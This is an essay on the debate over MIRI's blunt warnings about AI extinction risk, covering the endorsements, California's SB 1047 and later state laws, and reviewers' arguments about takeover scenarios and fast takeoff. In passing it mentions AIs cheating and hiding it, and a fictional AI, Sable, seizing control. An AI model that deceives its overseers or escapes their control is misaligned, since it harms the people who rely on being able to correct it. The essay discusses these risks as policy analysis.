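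Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected to the advice to treat the danger as obvious. He wrote that when a speaker acts as though a disputed claim were obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots or is an ideologue, and they feel less free to ask why. He preferred to state his concerns plainly while making clear which of them a newcomer might reasonably doubt. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. He had in mind people who argue so long about whether the chance of doom is 25% or 90% that, when an official asks how bad things look, they answer by describing their uncertainty. Such people are often quite sure that building superintelligence with so little understanding of it is reckless, and he wanted them to say that first.

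Content and tone are harder to separate when people are being candid about their moral opinions. In the same comments, Geoffrey Miller argued that courage also required calling AI developers evil and ostracizing them, since nobody would believe in a threat to their children from people who wouldn't denounce those responsible. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, answered that such tactics would be ineffective and that comparisons with Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Soares, as moderator, allowed discussion of whether failing to name a perceived evil was a failure of courage, but tried to steer readers away from arguing over whether people at AI companies are evil. Miller sincerely believed what he wrote, so a rule of saying what you believe applies to the insult as well as the warning, unless a separate rule about manners limits it.

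### Why not begin with something milder?

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares considers the suggestion that worried people should talk instead about lost jobs, bioterrorism or the water that data centers use. He calls this too clever by half. He repeats the essay's charge of insincerity and adds that if a speaker considers an issue secondary, the arguments for treating it as urgent won't quite make sense, and listeners will conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something.

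He adds that solving the milder problem would not solve the larger one. A law requiring labels on deepfakes would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and even good protection against AI-assisted bioterrorism would look quite different from a halt. Soares grants that the problems overlap and that pointing this out can win support. But he thinks the world is extremely unlikely to respond adequately to superintelligence without addressing it directly.

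Another argument for candor is that there may be too little time for a gradual approach. With twenty years, campaigners could perhaps lead the public step by step from familiar worries to strange ones. But in 2025 the heads of AI laboratories were saying that machines might outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. Soares hoped they were wrong but did not know that they were. If they were right, campaigners who moved slowly might still be talking about deepfakes when the decisive system arrived. This argument depends on short forecasts. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could accept everything else Soares says and still choose to go slowly.

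AI StopWatch fits this position fairly well despite its posts on other subjects, because MIRI does not hide that it cares most about extinction. The supplement argues against substituting other concerns for the one a group cares about most, but not against raising several concerns and being open about which matters most.

Soares writes there that he and Yudkowsky are "nerds to our bones" and claim no expertise in effective politics. Alfour, who had more experience of lobbying and designed ControlAI's program of briefing legislators directly about superintelligence, came to a similar view. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that ControlAI first ran short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, with results that were hard to interpret. Experts warned him against raising extinction with politicians. He now considers persuasion the easiest step,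 because legislators care about staying alive and most had never heard the argument. In his experience, it is harder to get their attention, inform them and find something useful for each of them to do. He bases this mainly on the 112 British lawmakers who have backed ControlAI's campaign. Commenters questioned how much a signature on a statement is worth.

### The dinner and the endorsements

Soares supports his argument with an anecdote and a set of book endorsements. At a dinner with an elected official, which he dates to late 2024, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe humanity "completely off the map", and he thought this could start in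 as little as three years. According to Soares, the guests later told him they were surprised, and they have spoken more frankly at meetings since. The book's supplement describes what seems to be the same dinner, with terrorists in place of Iranians.

This is good evidence that a roomful of people concerned about AI can badly underestimate a politician. It fits Soares's claims that milder worries are often no more welcome than warnings of extinction and that speakers mistake their own nervousness for a prediction of how listeners will react. It doesn't show that bluntness changes minds, because the official was already alarmed and was the one who spoke bluntly. It is also a single case, recounted by someone with a stake in the argument, and officials who accept such invitations are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Soares says some people have suggested to him that officials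 at these dinners say whatever they think their supporters want to hear. He can't share all the details of the dinners, so outsiders don't know how typical this one was.

The endorsements are easier to examine. In MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Bourgon published praise from, among others, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. He had assumed that far fewer people would put their names to a book with such a title. In his essay on courage, Soares was unusually open about whom MIRI had asked:

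| Whom MIRI approached | How they responded |
|---|---|
| National security professionals, about seven | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
| Prominent people with a slight personal connection, such as Bernanke, Church and the actor Stephen Fry | Most offered a solid endorsement |
| Celebrities who received an unsolicited email, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
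| Media personalities | A whole tier said they don't really endorse books, and many of these offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, and some gave private praise |

The national security result is the most informative because the total is known. Six favorable or partly favorable answers out of seven is a high rate, and these are the advisers Duleba had hoped to reach. But the numbers are tiny and come from memory. MIRI tried to keep a table of its approaches, which Soares says "quickly devolved into chaos". The six national security figures quoted in the book's supplement had all left the government posts it lists for them, so an endorsement probably carried less risk for them than it would for a serving official.

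Their statements also vary. Jon Wolfsthal, formerly a senior White House official for arms control, found the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was skeptical that AI would cause extinction, but he allowed that his skepticism might be a failure of imagination and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. His was the only statement Soares classed as qualified. Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that readers need not agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions, yet Soares evidently counted her among the five who gave strong praise. The endorsements show that respected people will publicly call the subject important, but they are weaker evidence that blunt argument persuades people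 of MIRI's conclusion.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *New endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argued about the selection of endorsers. One thought that blurbs are worth much less than job references, because an applicant can choose only among a few people who know the applicant's work well, whereas an author can send a book to a very long list of people, many of whom can't judge whether it is right. Another replied that plenty of groups concerned with AI had sought endorsements of this caliber for years and failed, so the blurbs were some evidence about the Overton window even if they were little evidence of the book's accuracy. A MIRI employee explained that, apart from known sympathizers, MIRI had mostly picked people whose praise would help, without knowing whether they would like the book. The employee would have guessed that Church, Schneier, Bernanke, Shanahan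 and Spaulding would each disagree with it.

That reduces the worry that MIRI asked only its friends. But it doesn't show how a gentler book by the same authors would have done. Such a book might have won over all seven national security professionals and some of the officials who declined. The refusals also matter. People who work in AI know the subject best but have careers to protect, so their silence could mean disagreement or caution. Elected officials are the people MIRI most needs, and private praise doesn't commit them to anything.

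A friend of Soares who had helped to draft SB 1047 said the endorsements slightly contradicted the friend's view of what people in Washington would accept, but cautioned that success in 2025 doesn't prove the approach would have worked in 2023. Soares conceded that other evidence was ambiguous too. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares thought Vance was finally thinking about the real problem.

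### Honesty as a duty and as a tactic

Soares and MIRI argue that people ought to say what they believe about a danger this grave, and that doing so works. People can accept either claim without the other. MIRI made both mildly in its January 2024 update, where it described candor as a way to bring key considerations into the Overton window and added that this sort of honesty tends to be "a good default". Leahy and Alfour had made both claims far more fiercely in 2023.

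They wrote that it is lying to hide your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others, whatever your intentions. Their main target was people who privately thought all progress toward artificial general intelligence should stop but publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building larger models subject to safety conditions. They argued that people should be honest even if they believed honesty raised the chance of doom.

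On this view, the duty to be candid requires only that the speaker holds the belief, that a softer message would leave listeners misinformed, and that misinforming them about something so serious is wrong. The duty doesn't depend on whether audiences are receptive, so it would still hold if a poll showed that blunt warnings backfire.

The argument is weakest where it treats silence as lying. One commenter compared moderate AI advocates to people who campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without mentioning that world peace would be better, and whom nobody calls liars. The commenter who had talked to AI policy staff thought that an adviser lies by giving a falsely reassuring answer when an official asks about an AI takeover, but not by failing to bring it up. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom the post accused of "the loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views and had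 often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the danger. Alfour, in *On lies and liars*, was unimpressed by the defense of omission. One critic had argued to him that leaving things out isn't lying, because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth.

The tactical claim, by contrast, assumes that listeners are receptive, that substitutes for candor have serious drawbacks, and that milder measures are inadequate or too slow. It doesn't depend on any view about omission. Leahy and Alfour added that when many people who favor a stop keep quiet, the few who say so look like cranks, and opponents can dismiss them as a fringe. Each person who speaks up, they argued, makes it easier for the next. They expected honest people to lose personally in the short term and to gain only if enough others joined them. This is a reason for a whole community to be candid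 together, but a weaker one for someone who has to go first.

Soares says that people regularly accuse him of being in love with truth and of trying to dodge a painful choice between honesty and effectiveness. If candor is both right and effective, he doesn't have to choose. That would be convenient for him, which is a reason to judge whether candor works by independent evidence, including surveys and how legislators have acted.

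Neither claim requires people to share MIRI's estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% is candid when they say 5%. Bensinger, of MIRI's communications team, made this explicit in 2026 when he complained of a "candor gap" at Anthropic. He thought the company could be far more frank while still believing it had a chance of solving alignment. He argued that its typical public statement was far more soothing than the most alarming passages written by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going really, really badly when asked on stage, but Bensinger cared about what an uninformed person would gather from the statements Anthropic worked hardest to spread.

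*You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends candor on different grounds. It sets the moral question aside and argues that hardly anyone can predict how a remark will change what is acceptable to say years later, because that requires foreseeing how allies, opponents and the press will react to the remark and then to one another. By its account, a sudden leap in AI technology moved the public after years of careful phrasing had not. The essay concludes that people should usually say what they think, since trying to calculate the effects is hopeless and candor will at least show them which objections recur and who really agrees with them.

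This argument supports MIRI against its more cautious allies, but it also counts against MIRI's own hope of "shattering" the Overton window, because that plan relies on a forecast of how the window will move. The essay's cautionary example is "Defund the Police", a deliberately extreme slogan that some activists adopted in 2020 to make smaller reforms look reasonable. Opponents defined the slogan and attached it to candidates who had never supported it, and the smaller reforms suffered by association. Unlike those activists, MIRI wants the extreme measure it calls for, but opponents could still use its words in the same way. The author was also unsure whether the advice to speak plainly applies to legislative negotiation, diplomacy and professional political campaigns, which is where MIRI would have to win a treaty.

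## The case for moderation and small steps

Many people who fear advanced AI think MIRI's bluntness is badly suited to the negotiation that produces laws. An advocate gets little of a legislator's time and can lose the chance of another meeting by making a claim that sounds absurd. A bill also needs votes from people who have never worried about extinction, so its supporters have to offer other reasons for backing it. Modest rules can pass for those other reasons. They may reduce some of the risk at once, and later legislators can build on them.

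Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made part of this case to US lawmakers. He said that long-term risks are hard to make policy about because they are abstract and distant, and that it may be best to start with "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". Bensinger later quoted the passage as an example of what is wrong with Anthropic's messages, but the idea of practice deserves serious consideration. A government that has never regulated AI companies has no experienced inspectors and no legal definition of a dangerous model, and it would need both to enforce a halt.

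### When half measures are worth having

One reviewer of the book, writing as Nomads Vagabonds, more or less accepted its warning but thought its demands unreasonable. The reviewer compared Yudkowsky and Soares to a watchman who fears dragons, insists on very strong defenses and refuses cheaper ones. The reviewer argued that people who really expect an apocalypse should ask only for what is politically possible, because even a 1% reduction in the risk is worth having. The blogger Zvi, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that this is a math problem and depends on whether the cheaper defenses stop dragons.

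Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a modest law has a 50% chance of passing and would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Its expected benefit is 0.5 points (0.5 × 1). A treaty with a 1% chance of success that would cut the risk by 50 points has the same expected benefit (0.01 × 50). MIRI thinks the law would achieve almost nothing. If it would cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, its expected benefit is 0.05 points, and the treaty is ten times better. But someone who puts the whole risk at 5% can't expect the treaty to remove more than five points, so its expected benefit is at most 0.05 points. If the law would still remove one point, it is at least ten times better than the treaty.

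Two people can honestly make the same calculation and choose opposite strategies. The one who uses mild language is also being candid, because that language describes what they believe.

The calculation assumes that advocates have to choose between small measures and the larger demand, but Zvi thinks they often don't. He believes small measures can help more than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and he advises people who agree with him to work for those measures while saying they would also support the larger demand. This approach fails only if the larger demand makes people less willing to vote for the smaller measures.

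### Starting from the listener's worries

*How to discuss AI Risks* is a short guide to tailoring the conversation to the listener. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. The guide suggests beginning with values everyone shares, such as wanting cars that don't blow up and medicines without unexpected side effects. It also advises speakers to find out what the other person thinks of AI before explaining their own view, because many ordinary complaints about AI lead toward the larger worry about its risks. Someone afraid of unemployment may really be afraid that people will lose control over their lives, and someone who distrusts information from AI is already thinking about deception.

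The center also recommends citing real incidents, such as deepfake frauds, and avoiding hyperbole. It wants speakers to admit uncertainty and offer some hope, because people feel hopeless when a warning includes no way to avoid the danger.

The center doesn't ask speakers to use euphemisms, and it prefers "human extinction" to "existential risk", which it considers jargon. A speaker who followed the whole guide could pass Soares's test of naming the core of the situation, so the disagreement is mostly about order. Soares would name the largest danger first, while the center would start with the listener's own concerns and work toward it. The risk of the center's approach is that a busy official leaves after hearing about deepfakes but before hearing about extinction. The PauseAI organizer's failure to recruit artists also suggests that people with a different complaint about AI don't always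 come to worry about extinction, though the organizer was posting in a Facebook group, not having the patient conversation the center recommends.

### What SB 1047 required

California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how much coalition politics could achieve in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund was one of three sponsors. The bill covered only AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. It also set a threshold of 10^26 calculations for training and covered modified versions if somebody had spent at least $10 million on them, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*.

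The bill would have required developers of these systems to test them for the ability to cause "critical harms" and to put safeguards in place. Such harms included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and developers would have faced a form of legal liability (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Before training began, a developer would also have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). The shutdown requirement applied only to models under the company's direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it would have done little about a system like the book's Sable once copies were running elsewhere.

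Other provisions protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. The cluster gave people who never thought about catastrophe a reason to like the bill. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, along with women's groups, youth activists and people in Hollywood. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought it.

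In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments to get the bill through. They dropped a planned regulatory division, leaving a smaller oversight board, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Soares wrote that the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth", which the legislature soon removed, and he described the result as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports. That understates the final bill, which still included the shutdown requirement.

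### The veto

The legislature passed the bill that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered systems based on their size and cost. Smaller, specialized systems might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting.

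Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Taken at face value, Newsom's reasons don't fit either of the lessons that supporters later drew. Weaker duties would not have answered his objection to the bill's choice of targets. But he also wanted rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science", and he cited approvingly more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. A bill about extinction would have been further from that. Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Buck Shlegeris, the AI safety researcher who had argued with Soares about manner, thought that lobbying by AI companies and investors had probably persuaded him.

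### Two explanations of one failure

Soares advised friends who were drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction and that preventing it requires strong, enforceable rules. In the essay on courage that MIRI published in June 2025, he recalled that one of them saw the bill's failure as proof that this advice was completely wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it.

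Soares pointed instead to complaints by Cruz and Vance that regulation would help China or established companies. He thought the message had failed because it didn't go as far as warning of extinction. But neither man mentions SB 1047 in the remarks Soares quoted, and a senator who had heard the extinction argument and disbelieved it could easily have said the same thing.

Soares conceded that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the evidence did not discriminate between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, shows why. In terms of odds it reads:

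odds after = odds before × P(E | bill too strong) / P(E | bill too timid)

Here E is the bill's failure, and P(E | bill too strong) is the probability of that failure if the friend's theory is right. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the friend initially favors "too strong" by 4 to 1, and Soares favors "too timid" by 4 to 1. If failure was likely under both theories, say 80%, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the veto doesn't change either person's odds.

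A small difference in the probabilities wouldn't help much. If they were 80% and 70%, the ratio would be about 1.14, which would move an undecided person from 50% to 53%. Settling the argument would take an event that one theory makes likely and the other unlikely, such as a blunt bill passing where a mild one had failed.

### Shlegeris and Soares on a blunter bill

Shlegeris argued in the comments under the forum copy of MIRI's essay that a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because opponents could have attacked it more easily and fewer people would have agreed that it was a step in the right direction. He couldn't see who would have opposed the actual bill but supported a stronger one. He also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover, though it was far from everything he wanted.

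Soares answered that he had wanted a bill designed around the extinction threat, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. His version would have said that it addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders. He had no firm opinion on whether it would have passed. He recalled telling the drafters that it was less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, and would matter much more if it became law, though he said this memory could be hindsight.

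That is a large concession about votes, but it leaves a disagreement about what a bill is for. Soares thought SB 1047's effect on the conversation had been somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thought it had perhaps turned Cruz and Vance against regulation and hardened some leading Democrats, including Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, against doing much. He also suspected that it had taught people that annual reports could more or less handle the problem. Wiener, by contrast, said after the veto that the debate had dramatically advanced AI safety around the world and had forced the big laboratories to be specific about the protections they could offer, though nobody measured the effects that he or Soares described.

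They also disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive. Shlegeris credited almost all of the change to AI getting better. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that his dinner with the alarmed official came before two striking advances, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap rival models. He thought that stories of AIs cheating and hiding it had swayed Washington at least as much as new abilities had, and that blunt people had been presenting such demonstrations and arguments to Congress for years. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both public by the summer of 2023, so his dates don't rule out Shlegeris's explanation.

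Shlegeris thought speakers should distinguish between claims the audience already accepts, claims it has rejected and claims it has never considered. When he talks about AI, he tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take our stuff. He admitted that he doesn't always manage this. A blog post had criticized him for treating strange beliefs as obvious in a talk where he was hoping the audience would push back.

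### A stop that makes things worse

The commenter who drew the comparison with Iran had a more basic objection to asking for a halt. If the chance of disaster is near 25%, things will probably turn out tolerably without a halt, and a clumsy one could make them worse. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way this could happen. It argues that alignment research based on theory alone had achieved very little and may even have spread misleading ideas, and it predicts that research would stall again during a pause.

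MIRI has reason to agree with the first half of that argument, since it has judged much of its own research a failure. It answers that a halt should last long enough for people to become much smarter and then do the research. This would make the halt more useful if it worked, but governments would have to keep it going for far longer.

Another commenter observed that many people who would stop AI development if they could end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. The commenter with the Iran analogy admitted to sometimes doing this, and now tries to say more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". This moderate therefore accepted part of Soares's criticism, but still refused to call for a stop without specifying what kind.

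### What modest bills have won

Three states have since passed laws of the kind moderates hoped for. Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe their main requirements:

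| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, respect protections for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

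The sequence supports the claim that legislators build on small steps. New York shortened California's reporting deadline from 15 days to three, and Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. SB 53 also gives some support to Soares's friend, who had thought a milder bill could pass. But Newsom may have changed his mind partly because of a year of AI progress and the advice of an expert group he appointed after the veto. Soares said that mild bills don't help much, not that they can't pass, so the passage of SB 53 is no evidence against his view.

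MIRI would probably consider these laws very minor progress. None of them limits how powerful a system a company may train. SB 53 lacks the shutdown requirement that remained in SB 1047, and a company could comply with it fully while building superintelligence. Soares's complaint that reporting duties make the danger look manageable applies to all three laws. On the other hand, officials could learn from incident reports and audits when to use the off-switch that MIRI wants governments to build. Two of the three laws are not yet in force, so it is too early to know whether companies' reports will be frank enough for that. A bill that bans superintelligence outright, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, tests the blunt approach more directly.

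### Do moderates hide what they believe?

Bensinger repeated the charge of concealment more sharply in 2026, when he answered a question on X about what effective altruists had done badly on AI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI safety.) He accused Amodei and a cluster of people around Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, of spinning what they said and playing down their concerns to avoid looking alarmist.

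The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, had publicly put the chance of doom at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably just pause. Amodei had said he wished there were five or ten more years before AI matched human abilities. According to Alexander, neither man had said that every plan except a pause was hopeless, because neither believed it. Alexander thought all the available plans were unlikely to work, so people should pursue all of them at once. He felt that MIRI and some people at PauseAI were attacking everybody else's plans. He also said he often met readers who took AI risk seriously because of something he had written, after MIRI had put them off the subject. These readers are a self-selected group, since people whom MIRI persuaded have less reason to thank Alexander.

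Shlegeris disagreed with both. He thought Bensinger had badly misdescribed the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI, and said they had never pressed him to play down his worries. He did acknowledge that some effective altruists are shy or equivocal about their beliefs. He also thought Alexander blamed MIRI too much, because most of Amodei's audience has never heard of it. He wanted MIRI to have less influence mainly because he thought some of its beliefs were wrong and led it to make unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations, rather than because it was open about high risk.

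A similar argument had followed the book. Some people say that superintelligence is hard to predict but has a worryingly high chance of killing everyone. According to *lukeprog's quick takes*, Yudkowsky suspected that they choose this milder wording largely because of what one can say "in polite company". lukeprog, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replied with a personal view held since 2010 and explained that the organization had no single view.

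It can be hard to tell sincerity from evasion, as with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly. Shlegeris believed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, and Alexander thought that much of the rest was something like permanent dictatorship. If they are right, Amodei is much less worried than MIRI about the danger MIRI cares about most, and his calmer tone is sincere. But a member of the public who heard the 25% figure couldn't know what it covered, which was part of Bensinger's complaint.

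Amodei's advice to lawmakers is harder to defend. Bensinger argued that even someone who wants to start with nearer risks shouldn't call the others "long-term" and "distant" while expecting enormously powerful AI within a few years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Bensinger quoted, wished that Amodei would separate what a reasonable government should do from what he thinks possible with limited political will. Paul Christiano had done so in 2023, when he wrote that an effectively enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly further but looked unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. A moderate can tell a legislator both what the government should do and what seems politically possible, and then ask for a small law without calling the other risks distant.

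By the end of the argument, Bensinger had apologized for seeming to accuse all of Open Philanthropy's staff and called his phrasing sloppy. Alexander had withdrawn his suggestion that MIRI had a deliberate strategy of undermining effective altruists.

Bensinger had misread another moderate before this exchange. He had taken the philosopher William MacAskill's short review of the book to mean that alignment was going well and the leading laboratories were sensible. In a conversation that Bensinger posted, Shlegeris pointed to MacAskill's statement that the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI is "enormously important". Shlegeris thought MacAskill put that risk at about 5%, considered this far too high, and saw the companies as reckless. He added that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine, because of Y" as "Y is a plan that guarantees it will be fine". Bensinger said this was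 helpful to know.

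## Allies who want plain speech but reject MIRI's certainty

Some of the closest readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already believed that AI might kill everyone, and several had been saying so in public for years. They thought Yudkowsky and Soares sounded surer than their argument allowed, though they didn't want the two to be vaguer. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, held that the only question that matters about a claim like the book's is whether it is correct. These readers disagreed about how much an overconfident book can hurt a cause they share.

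### Recommending a book they only partly believe

In his review of the book, released in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled questioning MIRI before the book came out, when he was handing out grants. He asked why he should fund MIRI instead of groups with more Harvard graduates or a more famous spokesman. MIRI answered that it offered "moral clarity".

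Alexander counts himself among the uncertain, who see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30% chance that AI turns against humanity in a catastrophic way. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, study how AIs form goals, and decide on larger measures once the danger is clearer. He wrote that MIRI sees this as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. He found MIRI cagey about its own estimate, which he guessed was around 95 to 99%.

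He also noticed that each camp sincerely believes its own position and thinks its own message is better public relations. People's forecasts of the book's effect seem to follow their opinion of its argument, which is a good reason to judge its accuracy separately from its likely effect.

Alexander still recommended the book to general readers, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's much harsher review in Asterisk magazine. So did Zvi Mowshowitz, who came closer than Alexander to agreeing with it. Mowshowitz would put "probably" before "dies" and otherwise accept the thesis. The change barely affects what he thinks people should do, because he considers it highly unwise to build something that will probably kill everyone.

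The book's online supplement contains a sort of answer to him. It says the title isn't meant to convey complete certainty, and compares it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody stops to mention it. The comparison fairly describes how people talk in emergencies, but it works because everyone agrees that poison is dangerous. If half the chemists in the room thought the vial was probably harmless, the friend would want to know how sure the person shouting was.

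Transformer's *Book Review* was less favorable, though its author also wanted a wake-up call. The reviewer called the book "such a chore to read", criticized its smug prose and its five pages about nuclear reactors, and said it neglected much of the growing experimental evidence for its own case. The reviewer also thought the argument had a gap, because a superintelligence might well have goals very different from ours and still keep us around, as humans do with monkeys. A reader replied in the comments that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and that the supplement covers both this objection and the newer experiments.

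Taste probably explains some of this, since the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris liked the writing throughout. Transformer's complaint about the policy chapter is more useful to MIRI, which could act on it without weakening the chapter's proposal. The reviewer pointed out that all international agreements rest implicitly on military force, so Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need to describe theirs in the most shocking way available. The reviewer even agreed that people must at some point stop building more powerful systems until they know how to make advanced AI safe.

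### What happens before superintelligence

Shlegeris called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation, for a general audience, of why AI might turn out misaligned. He thought the last part was pretty bad and suggested skipping it. His main objection was that Yudkowsky and Soares move back and forth between the careful thesis, with its conditions about present techniques and understanding, and the bare title. To get from one to the other, he wrote, they need an argument like this:

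1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Superintelligence may in fact arrive in a very different world, perhaps decades from now, after researchers have worked with fairly powerful AIs for years.
3. Those differences don't change the outcome.
4. Therefore everyone will die.

Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the first step but rejects the third, and he complained that the book says almost nothing about the second or third. He imagines that when superintelligence arrives, researchers will already be used to seeing their AIs do unintended things with noticeably bad results. He thinks the years before then offer many chances to reduce the danger, and that most effort should go into using them.

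He had argued about this with defenders of MIRI's explainer for newcomers the month before the book appeared. One of them asked him to imagine a city raising a dragon. However much the keepers learn while the dragon is a baby, those lessons have to carry over correctly the first time it is strong enough to defeat the army, whether it took a day or a decade to grow. Shlegeris answered that lessons often do carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that this case is different, he argued, MIRI would have to explain which changes matter and why.

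The defender then supposed that 24 things change between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can. Careful researchers see early signs of 12 and imagine another 6, which leaves 6 that nobody has foreseen. Suppose researchers handle the first 18 perfectly, and each of the last 6 has an independent 20% chance of being fatal. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Nobody has measured the chance that each unforeseen change is fatal, so the same argument can support a view near MIRI's pessimism or one near Alexander's moderate worry.

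Shlegeris would gladly have endorsed the weaker claim that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that no reason for hope is airtight, and that developers should have to show an extremely low probability of extinction. He still recommended the book to lay readers because he knew of nothing half as good at making the basic case. He was less keen on its authors as representatives of AI safety. He thought they often fail to persuade informed audiences, partly because they don't know much about experimental machine learning and can strike people in that field as blowhards.

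### Collier and the single attempt

Clara Collier also worries about superintelligence, but she did not think the book deserved a recommendation just because it might make more people worry. She wrote that slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for different policies. In her view, the proposed limit of eight advanced chips follows from specific beliefs: that the danger will be a single AI, that no other system can monitor or counter it, and that it will improve its own code so well that the amount of hardware hardly matters. Someone who expects several AIs to improve gradually, under observation, has less reason to shut everything down.

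She was most struck by how little the book says about fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it on most or all intellectual tasks. By her count, the idea gets two sentences in the introduction. Yet she thought the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on fast takeoff, because gradual progress would give people many earlier tries to learn from.

Collier also suspected that MIRI doesn't revise its conclusions in response to evidence. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand, and he predicted that those AIs would have alien goals. Companies now use a completely different method, training AIs on human writing, and he still predicts alien goals. She thought human writing might even make the AIs' motives less alien.

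Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. To show this, the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable leaves out runaway self-improvement until after Sable controls the planet. Harms agreed that slow progress would help and that work on present systems is worth doing. But he argued that such work gives people practice on easier problems and would not give them a second attempt at the final one. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Decades of experience with spacecraft would be relevant, but there would still be only one chance to deflect it.

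Harms also rejected a remark in Collier's review that mainstream safety groups think the chip limit would ruin the world economy. Eight top chips cost more than $200,000, so few people own that many, and everyone could keep using the AI tools they already have. Harms argued that giving up future gains is not the same as becoming poorer.

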